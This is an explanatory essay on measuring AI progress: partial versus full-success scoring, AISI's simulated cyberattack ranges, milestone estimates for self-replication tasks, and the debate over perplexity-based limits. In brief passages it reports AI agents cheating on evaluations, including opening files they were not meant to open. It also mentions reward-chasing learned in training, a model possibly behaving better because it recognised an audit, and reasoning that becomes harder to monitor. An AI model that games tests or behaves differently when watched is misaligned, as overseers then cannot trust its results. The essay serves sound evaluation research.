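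The Elo system, which comes from chess, can turn such preferences into a scaling curve. It gives each competitor a rating, and a difference of d points means that the higher-rated one should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An 80% win rate corresponds to a rating difference of about 241 points. The ratings have no natural zero, so an agent can gain hundreds of points while its work remains unusable. Including a professional's work among the competitors gives the scale a reference point. Someone deciding whether to replace a contractor still needs the completion rate, because a client cannot use a half-finished building plan, even if it is better than last year's.

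### From steps to full success

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, whatever happened on the others. On average it completes nine steps, but it completes all ten only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. Researchers could accurately report either that the agent "gets 90% of the task right" or that it "fails about two times in three".

The agent averages nine completed steps only if it can attempt every step. When each step depends on the one before, the first failure ends the run, and the average falls to 5.9.

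| Chance of success at each step | Average steps, if the agent attempts all ten | Average steps, if the first failure ends the run | All ten steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 3.6 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 7.6 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 90% |

Two evaluators could both report "average steps completed" but get differently shaped curves if only one of them lets the agent continue after a failure.

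The figures in the last column are also correct only if failures are independent. If failures cluster in the same runs, full success is more common, as with wrong tokens in a long answer.

Some safety researchers have used milestones to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 for tasks related to an AI agent's ability to spread copies of itself. For each milestone, they ran the agent ten times from a starting point where all the earlier steps were already done. They then combined the results into a range for the chance of completing the whole task.

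On one task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues first treated every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate for one milestone is 1/12, and multiplying four of these gives about a 1 in 21,000 chance of passing all four. To allow for uncertainty, they reported an upper limit on that chance, which was below 1 in 2,700.

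Under the same statistical assumptions, an evaluator who ran the whole task 40 times and saw it fail every time could only put the upper limit at about 1 in 12. The milestone method gives a far lower limit from the same number of runs because it assumes that the agent must pass all four milestones and that its chances at each are unrelated. It also assumes that the agent does as well from a prepared starting point as from one it reached itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* questions this last assumption and cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. An agent might skip a milestone, or do better continuing its own work than taking over someone else's. An underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

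### Step counts on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has scored agents on simulated cyberattacks by steps completed and by full success. The planned attack on one of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

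Every model before Mythos Preview scored 0 on the all-or-nothing measure. Only the step count showed that Opus 4.6, released in February, was getting about halfway. That was a useful warning, although it came only about two months before the first full success and didn't indicate when that success would come.

Ten runs with an average of 22 steps contain about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete runs. The model sometimes finished and otherwise did about as well as its predecessor, but a reader who saw only the averages might think it usually got a little further.

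Step counts are hard to convert into success rates because a few steps are probably much harder than the rest. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 of 32 steps would complete about 22% of its runs. It would then have only about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row, as Opus 4.6 did, though ten runs are too few to settle the matter. If a few steps are much harder, a model can gain many easy steps without getting much closer to the end, then start finishing once it can pass one or two hard ones.

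Early progress on a long task can be misleading. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step count alone cannot show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for that step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

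Step counts also depend on how long an agent can keep trying. AISI limited most runs to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. A lower limit would have reduced its average number of steps and its chance of finishing, so two evaluators with different limits could get different curves from the same model and network.

Full successes soon became more common. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

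AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planned route, so the designers cannot simply list the steps in advance and count them, as they did for The Last Ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received only one final objective.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. On a chart of success by release date, the score goes straight from 0 to 100%.

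Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The step counts on The Last Ones had shown that agents were improving quickly, but not when one would get through a better-defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved Zero Energy. Yet it had the best result on The Last Ones when AISI compared it with other models, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, as The Decoder reported in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

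This is evidence against using partial credit on an easy task to forecast full success on a harder one, but it is weaker evidence against partial credit on the harder task itself. An evaluator could, for instance, record how many of the network's main sections an agent controls, whatever route it takes, which would show whether a failed run had come close.

AISI's forecast may also have been less wrong than it looks. Help Net Security notes that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they solved an easier version of the test.

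Counting only completed runs is a scoring rule, because it leaves out runs that did not finish. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished. An unfinished run may count as a failure if the model ran out of time, but not if the testing equipment failed. Even 12 successes out of 12 do not establish perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about 5% of the time.

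### The case against partial credit

Many tasks have no value until they are finished. A program with one missing bracket may not run at all, and a payroll calculation with one wrong digit pays someone the wrong amount. Token edit distance would still give that calculation most of the marks. A company that judges an agent by the average share of steps it completes could end up relying on a system that rarely produces anything usable, even though it almost always gets close.

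Partial credit can also reward the easy parts of a task. In PaperBench, o1 initially scored higher than the human experts, but it mostly stopped improving after the first hour and fell behind them after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that it was good at writing a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it. An evaluator who compared them only early on would have concluded that o1 was the better researcher.

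PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that awards marks only for writing code and does not check whether the code works when run. In one comparison, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between its scores on the two versions was 0.48, so differences in one account for only about 23% of the variation in the other. This is weak, especially as the full benchmark also gives marks for code. PaperBench recommends Code-Dev only as a rough first indication.

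Someone also has to grade the partial results. Human experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, which cost about $66 per attempt. On five papers, it matched the human graders' decisions about 83% of the time. It can also mark the same work differently on different occasions.

Such errors can change the shape of a scaling curve. Suppose the judge gets 17% of requirements wrong, whether or not the agent has met them. An agent that truly meets 20% of the requirements would then score

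0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 30%

and one that meets 80% would score 70%. The judge would shrink a 60-point improvement to 40 points. PaperBench's judge is probably more accurate than this on poor work, since one weak agent scored only 2.6% overall, which would be impossible if the judge passed 17% of all unmet requirements. Some failures are easy to grade. An agent that does not supply a script for running its code, for example, automatically gets no marks for running it or matching the results. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the mixture of requirements and on how good the work is, so evaluators cannot correct it with a single figure.

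A final outcome is often easier to check. In Zero Energy, the agents had to recover one secret value, which a program can compare with the correct one. But if full success means passing every item in a long rubric, judging errors matter more than they do for partial credit. With an 83% accurate judge, even a perfect attempt would have only about a 16% chance of passing all ten items in a rubric.

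Scoring only full success also requires a rule for cheating. METR (2026), for instance, estimated how long a software task could be, in human working time, for GPT-5.6 Sol to have a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the longer figure is well outside the range that METR considers reliable. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer in a file it was not supposed to open still achieves the final outcome, so evaluators can detect the cheating only by checking how the agent got there.

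### Why near misses matter to a planner

These objections are strongest when someone has to decide whether to use an agent today. Someone planning for future models needs to tell apart agents that rarely or never finish the task. In the ten-step example, an agent with a 50% chance of success at each step would almost certainly fail all ten of ten runs, and so would a much worse one. An agent with an 80% chance at each step would have about a 32% chance of failing all ten. An all-or-nothing score would often put all of these agents at 0, while a step count would separate them.

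Near misses also matter because later gains can be large. On a ten-step task, raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 95% adds only half a step to the average number completed, but it raises the rate of full success from 35% to 60%. A developer who waits for a high completion rate before preparing safeguards may have only the time between two models to prepare them.

If an agent completes nine of ten steps in a dangerous task and a moderately skilled person can do the tenth, the danger already exists, even though the agent scores 0 for full success. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker in Zero Energy. A step count would not fully measure this either, because it does not show whether a person could do the missing step. Evaluators would have to test people working with the agent.

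A planner therefore has good reason to want partial credit, but needs evidence that it is related to full success on the task in question. The most direct check is to record how many steps several generations of models complete and see whether progress in earlier models was followed by later models finishing the task. This happened on The Last Ones, but that is a single network with few models. PaperBench's Code-Dev results show that the relationship can be weak even between two scores from the same rubric.

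### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

An evaluator who runs an agent several times has another choice to make. If the agent has a probability p of full success on each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k tries = p^k

An agent that completes the ten-step task 35% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about a 0.5% chance of succeeding all five times. An evaluator could correctly report any of these three figures.

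Each choice changes when an ability seems to appear on a scaling curve. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, so counting a task as solved if any try succeeds makes weak abilities visible early, much as PassUntil does. Requiring every try to succeed makes an ability seem to appear later. For tasks where the chance of a perfect answer is p^L, where p here is the chance of getting one token right and L is the number of tokens, requiring k perfect answers has the same effect as making the answer k times as long.

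An average success rate over many tasks is not enough to calculate either figure. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reported an average success rate of 52% in one category of challenges. Very different agents could produce that average. The table shows the results that two extreme cases would give over five tries at each challenge.

| How an agent could average 52% | Challenges solved at least once | Challenges solved every time |
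|---|---|---|
| Always solves 52% of the challenges and never solves the rest | 52% | 52% |
| Has a 52% chance on every attempt at every challenge | 97% | 4% |

An agent of the first kind reliably solves a known set of problems, while the second kind is unreliable on every problem but will solve nearly any of them given enough attempts. A reader needs the result of each run on each problem to tell the two apart.

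The right metric depends on what happens after a failure. Someone looking for a mathematical proof can run an agent a hundred times and discard 99 failed attempts, provided that a program can recognise the correct one. The relevant metric is then at least one success in k tries, together with the cost of the tries. A hospital that uses an agent to calculate drug doses needs every calculation to be right, so it should use success in all k tries, with k in the thousands. An attacker's situation is more like the proof search if failed attempts have no consequences, but a failed attack may alert the defenders. The Last Ones did not penalise agents for actions that would have triggered an alarm, so repeated tries were easier there than they would be against a well-monitored company.

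The metric should match the decision, and people use the same evaluation to make different decisions. A government preparing for the next generation of models may want the average number of steps completed and the chance of at least one success in many tries. A company buying an agent may want the share of tasks that it completes every time. Requiring all researchers to publish only one of these figures would leave one group without the information it needs.

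Evaluators do not have to choose between partial credit and full success if they publish item-level results, which for long tasks means the steps, final outcome and cost of every run. To make results comparable, they would still need the same tasks, the same limits on time and tokens, and the same rules for cheating and unfinished runs.

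## Perplexity as a shared yardstick for all developers

Developers already measure loss during training, so loss, or the perplexity calculated from it, is an obvious candidate for a continuous metric that all of them could publish. Measuring loss requires only text that the model has never seen, whereas scoring a long task requires a rubric or a list of steps, and usually a judge.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits tied to it. He made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published along with loss figures of a kind that companies usually keep secret.

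### What OpenAI published and proposed

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs such as correct solutions. OpenAI's figures describe only the base models. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

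The figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. Pachocki links several levels to abilities that appeared at about those losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, gives more precise values for the newest models, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released.

| Log-perplexity | Model at that level | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
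|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki argues for perplexity on the grounds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Benchmarks cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. Those from GPT-2's day were largely useless by GPT-4, and most modern ones would be pointless for GPT-2. If new abilities mainly come from better prediction, falling loss is a warning that more may appear, even if no test for them exists.

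Developers would therefore agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of an advance that would be enough is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a value for the first limit or a date.

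The evidence linking loss to abilities comes from the history of one company's models. Almost everything about those models improved over the same years, including the post-training methods. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results arrived when Pachocki says they did, but doubts that the lower loss caused them. A warning that something will appear at around 0.7 is also much less useful to a planner than a forecast of what will appear.

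Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a shared yardstick. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not measure progress made outside pretraining. And nobody knows how low it can go.

According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, a point related to the second weakness. A model that predicts a company's code very well will also predict the bugs in it.

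Progress is hard to judge because the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is unknown. Programmers choose names and write comments as they like, so even a perfect model of code would have a loss above zero. Suppose the floor is 0.6. Reducing the loss from 0.761 to 0.70 would then be 38% of the possible improvement. If the floor is 0.3, the same reduction would be only 13%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he expects each small gain to correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

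### What the numbers mean for a single token

As in the formulas of Schaeffer and colleagues, exp(−loss) is the typical probability of the correct token, provided that the loss uses natural logarithms. Researchers normally use them for cross-entropy loss, which Pachocki treats as equivalent to log-perplexity. The formula gives

GPT-3.5: exp(−0.99) = 37%

GPT-6.2 Astra: exp(−0.761) = 47%

With logarithms to base 2, the figures would be 50% and 59%.

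These are geometric means, so a few badly predicted tokens lower them a lot. If a model gives nine tokens a probability of 0.99 each and a tenth 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.89 but the geometric mean is 0.63. The same figure could therefore come from a model that is moderately unsure about every token or from one that predicts most tokens almost perfectly and a few very badly.

The increase from 37% to 47%, which separates the first ChatGPT from a model that solves open problems, looks small but compounds over a passage. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a typical 100-token stretch of the test code about nine billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, because exp(100 × 0.229) is about 9 × 10⁹. Neither the ten-percentage-point increase nor the nine-billion-fold ratio measures how much more capable the model is.

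### Tokenisers and test texts

Loss is an average per token, and developers use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same 40-byte line of code a probability of exp(−8), or about 0.03%. (A byte holds one character of ordinary code.) Model A's tokeniser divides the line into ten tokens and model B's into eight.

| | Tokens | Loss on the whole line | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
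|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

Model B looks much worse per token only because it spreads the same total over fewer tokens. On OpenAI's scale, a difference of 0.2 would separate GPT-3.5 from one of the newest models.

Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

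bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits. For model A, the result is (0.8 × 10) / (0.693 × 40), or 0.29 bits per byte. A developer can calculate this figure for any base model, but a reader who has only the published loss also needs to know how many tokens and bytes the test text contains.

Microsoft has made one direct comparison with another company's model. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI work, reported that the base model MAI-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as saying that the numbers are comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and uses the same tokeniser. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that developers would need bits per byte and different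 test sets to compare models more widely.

Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in the test text. A model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than a model trained mostly on conversation, even if the second is better at many other things. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's own early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained on so little code that their loss on it is a poor guide to their general abilities. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss can even change which training data looks better.

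A common metric is thus of little use here without a common test set, which someone would have to choose. A published text will end up in training data, but keeping it secret requires developers to trust whoever holds it, and OpenAI is unlikely to give every competitor a copy of its code. An outside body could hold a mixture of private texts and run the base models on them, but it would need special access, because companies normally release only the versions produced by later training.

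### A sevenfold acceleration, or an artefact

Developers can still compare their own successive models, and across OpenAI's models, loss has recently fallen much faster than before. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 published values by fitting two straight lines, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The size of the acceleration depends on the fitting method, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

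Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI's own contributions. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little test text.

A small test set is unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, because all the models are tested on the same text and unusually hard passages mostly cancel out when comparing them. Systematic bias is a greater danger. If the training data for the 2026 models resembled OpenAI's code more closely than earlier training data did, loss on that code would fall faster than loss on other text. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

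The tokeniser may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not be corrected for the switch. GPT-4's loss is about 0.91 and GPT-4o's is 0.904, an improvement of about 0.006. If the new tokeniser divides the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss per old token would be 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.859, and the improvement would be about 0.05. The decline before 2026 would then be steeper, and the acceleration would shrink from about sevenfold to roughly fourfold. It would not disappear, because the tokeniser changed in 2024 and the acceleration began in 2026.

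Anthropic's models provide a partial check. Their loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. This acceleration is smaller, but a peculiarity of OpenAI's code cannot explain it because Anthropic uses its own test data.

### Anthropic's reply

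Those figures come from Anthropic's response to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing rare data, published Anthropic's curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's 0.225 is far below OpenAI's 0.732, but this does not mean Anthropic is ahead.

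Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on loss is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing the loss of the base model. To show this, Kaplan set the loss of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. 机器之心 reproduces the values:

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
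|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that developers could raise their reported loss while giving up almost nothing. For example, they could change how they end pretraining or train partly on a different objective, and later training would make up for any harm. Customers never use the base model, so they would not notice. A developer that wanted to lower its score on an index of finished models would have to sell a worse product or lie.

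Kaplan thinks a limit might even make AI less safe by pushing developers towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan has some preliminary evidence that models built on larger base models behave better. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit.

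Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's worries, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train and would then move faster once they could go past it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check models that companies use only internally. Developers would also wait a while before using a new model to help build its successors.

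### What remains of OpenAI's case

Kaplan's central objection is that written reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing perplexity. Pachocki had already conceded this, and also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two therefore agree that perplexity is informative but insufficient, and disagree about how much weight to give it.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3. According to Pachocki, pretraining creates latent abilities and reinforcement learning draws them out. GPT-4.5 had the better base model and might well have beaten o3 if it had gone through the same reinforcement learning. Stopping GPT-4.5 first could therefore be correct if the limit is meant to prevent developers from creating dangerous potential. The comparison is a stronger objection to a limit meant to reflect what a model can do at release.

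Loss also has the advantage that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, whereas an index of finished abilities requires a finished model, which staff may already be using. Better prediction also carries a risk. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, while Pachocki claims that safety research will not keep up, but both views are forecasts.

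Kaplan's data even support Pachocki's case against a third option, training compute. Laws in California and New York identify the most advanced models partly by whether their training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some of the most capable. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and considers total training compute much less informative than loss.

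### Ranking models and measuring the distance between them

Describing changes in a score as "smooth" or "accelerating" assumes that the sizes of the differences between values are meaningful, as well as their order. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may finish a second behind the winner and an hour ahead of third place. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured.

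Log-perplexity is a good interval scale for prediction because a fall of 0.1 always multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by the same factor. That does not mean each fall of 0.1 adds the same amount of intelligence, and Pachocki expects that it does not. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this objection to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written of "linearly increasing intelligence". The phrase is meaningful only if intelligence comes in equal steps, and the essay argues that nobody has shown that it does.

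The distinction matters for claims of acceleration but not for proposed limits. Anyone who claims that intelligence is growing seven times as fast has to assume that 0.02 in the 0.9s is worth as much as 0.02 in the 0.8s. A limit needs only the order to be right, because developers just have to know whether a model is above or below it. The order is also enough to measure delay. If one company reaches a level in June and another reaches it in December on the same test, the second is six months behind on any scale that preserves the order.

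The case of o3 and GPT-4.5 is thus the more serious problem for a perplexity limit, because perplexity does not even rank the two in the order of the finished models' abilities. Rescaling one measure would not reconcile it with the other either, because the index rose faster when loss was almost flat. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, they gained about 27 points while loss fell by 0.141.

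METR has found the same mismatch with more models. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output for a time and then shifted towards better prediction. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. If it is right, neither curve is wrong, and a standard that kept only one of them would hide part of what happened.

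### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Kaplan's preferred kind of measure has its own problem with scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds on the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It applies item response theory, the method behind adaptive tests, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a discrimination d. The formula gives an AI model's expected score on a benchmark instead of its chance of answering a question correctly.

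A program searches for the values of C, D and d that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a discrimination of 1. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and a new model takes only the hard one, and each scores 50%. A third model takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one.

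If the third model's ability is set at 0, its scores imply a difficulty of −2 for the easy benchmark and 2 for the hard one. A model that scores 50% has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the old model is at −2 and the new one at 2. This puts the two models on the same scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. The index can therefore include models from several years without needing a benchmark that suits all of them. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks to public ones in the same way, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method.

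The index's units are a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. In the units of the underlying framework, Epoch AI estimates that leading models improve by about 0.6 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is about 13 points on the index. The conversion is harmless because equal steps stay equal, as they do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

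The choice of formula affects how fast ability appears to grow. Suppose a model's ability C rises by 1 every year, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Someone else could define ability as T = e^C, which grows exponentially, and get exactly the same expected scores with the formula T / (1 + T).

| Year | Benchmark score | Ability C | Ability T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −2 | 0.14 |
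| 2 | 27% | −1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

Progress is steady in C and accelerates in T, while growth in the raw score speeds up and then slows down. All three columns rank the models in the same order. C and T fit the data equally well, so no amount of benchmark data could show which ability scale is the true one. The ECI's steps are equal only because its formula defines them that way.

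Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covered as in the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration from October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence of a real change, particularly since reasoning models arrived at about the same time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, because that makes its growth roughly linear. Measured in hours, a horizon that doubles every few months is always accelerating, even if its doubling time stays the same.

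An abrupt change in a curve's slope is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual bend. If the slope doubles on a particular date, it still doubles on that date after any smooth rescaling, because the rescaling stretches the curve equally just before and just after. But with only a few leading models a year, a sudden change and a gradual one look much the same. The early scores are also uncertain. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, while the interval for GPT-5.1 is only about three points wide. This makes it harder to estimate how much progress has sped up, because the estimate depends on the early pace as much as the recent one.

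The ranking of models is more reliable where the gaps between their scores are large. On Epoch's figures, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) and o3 scores 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9). The intervals do not overlap, so Kaplan's example does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. But applying a limit also depends on the exact scores. Anthropic's version of the index gives o3 a score of 149, about two points higher than Epoch's. If developers had agreed to stop at 148, o3 would have been over the limit on Anthropic's version but under it on Epoch's.

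## How charts and headlines shape public impressions of progress

Few people outside the AI companies follow log-perplexity or the ECI. The scaling curve that reached newspapers and investors is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete against each model's release date. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a syndicated New York Times feature from April 2026, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart and AI companies competing for the highest score. Many readers see only one number for each model, such as "12 hours". That number depends on METR's choice of tasks, success rate and curve.

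### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the chart, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average would be about 3.7 hours, because one slow attempt raises it a lot. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

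An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

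horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the same note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts the following:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
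| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

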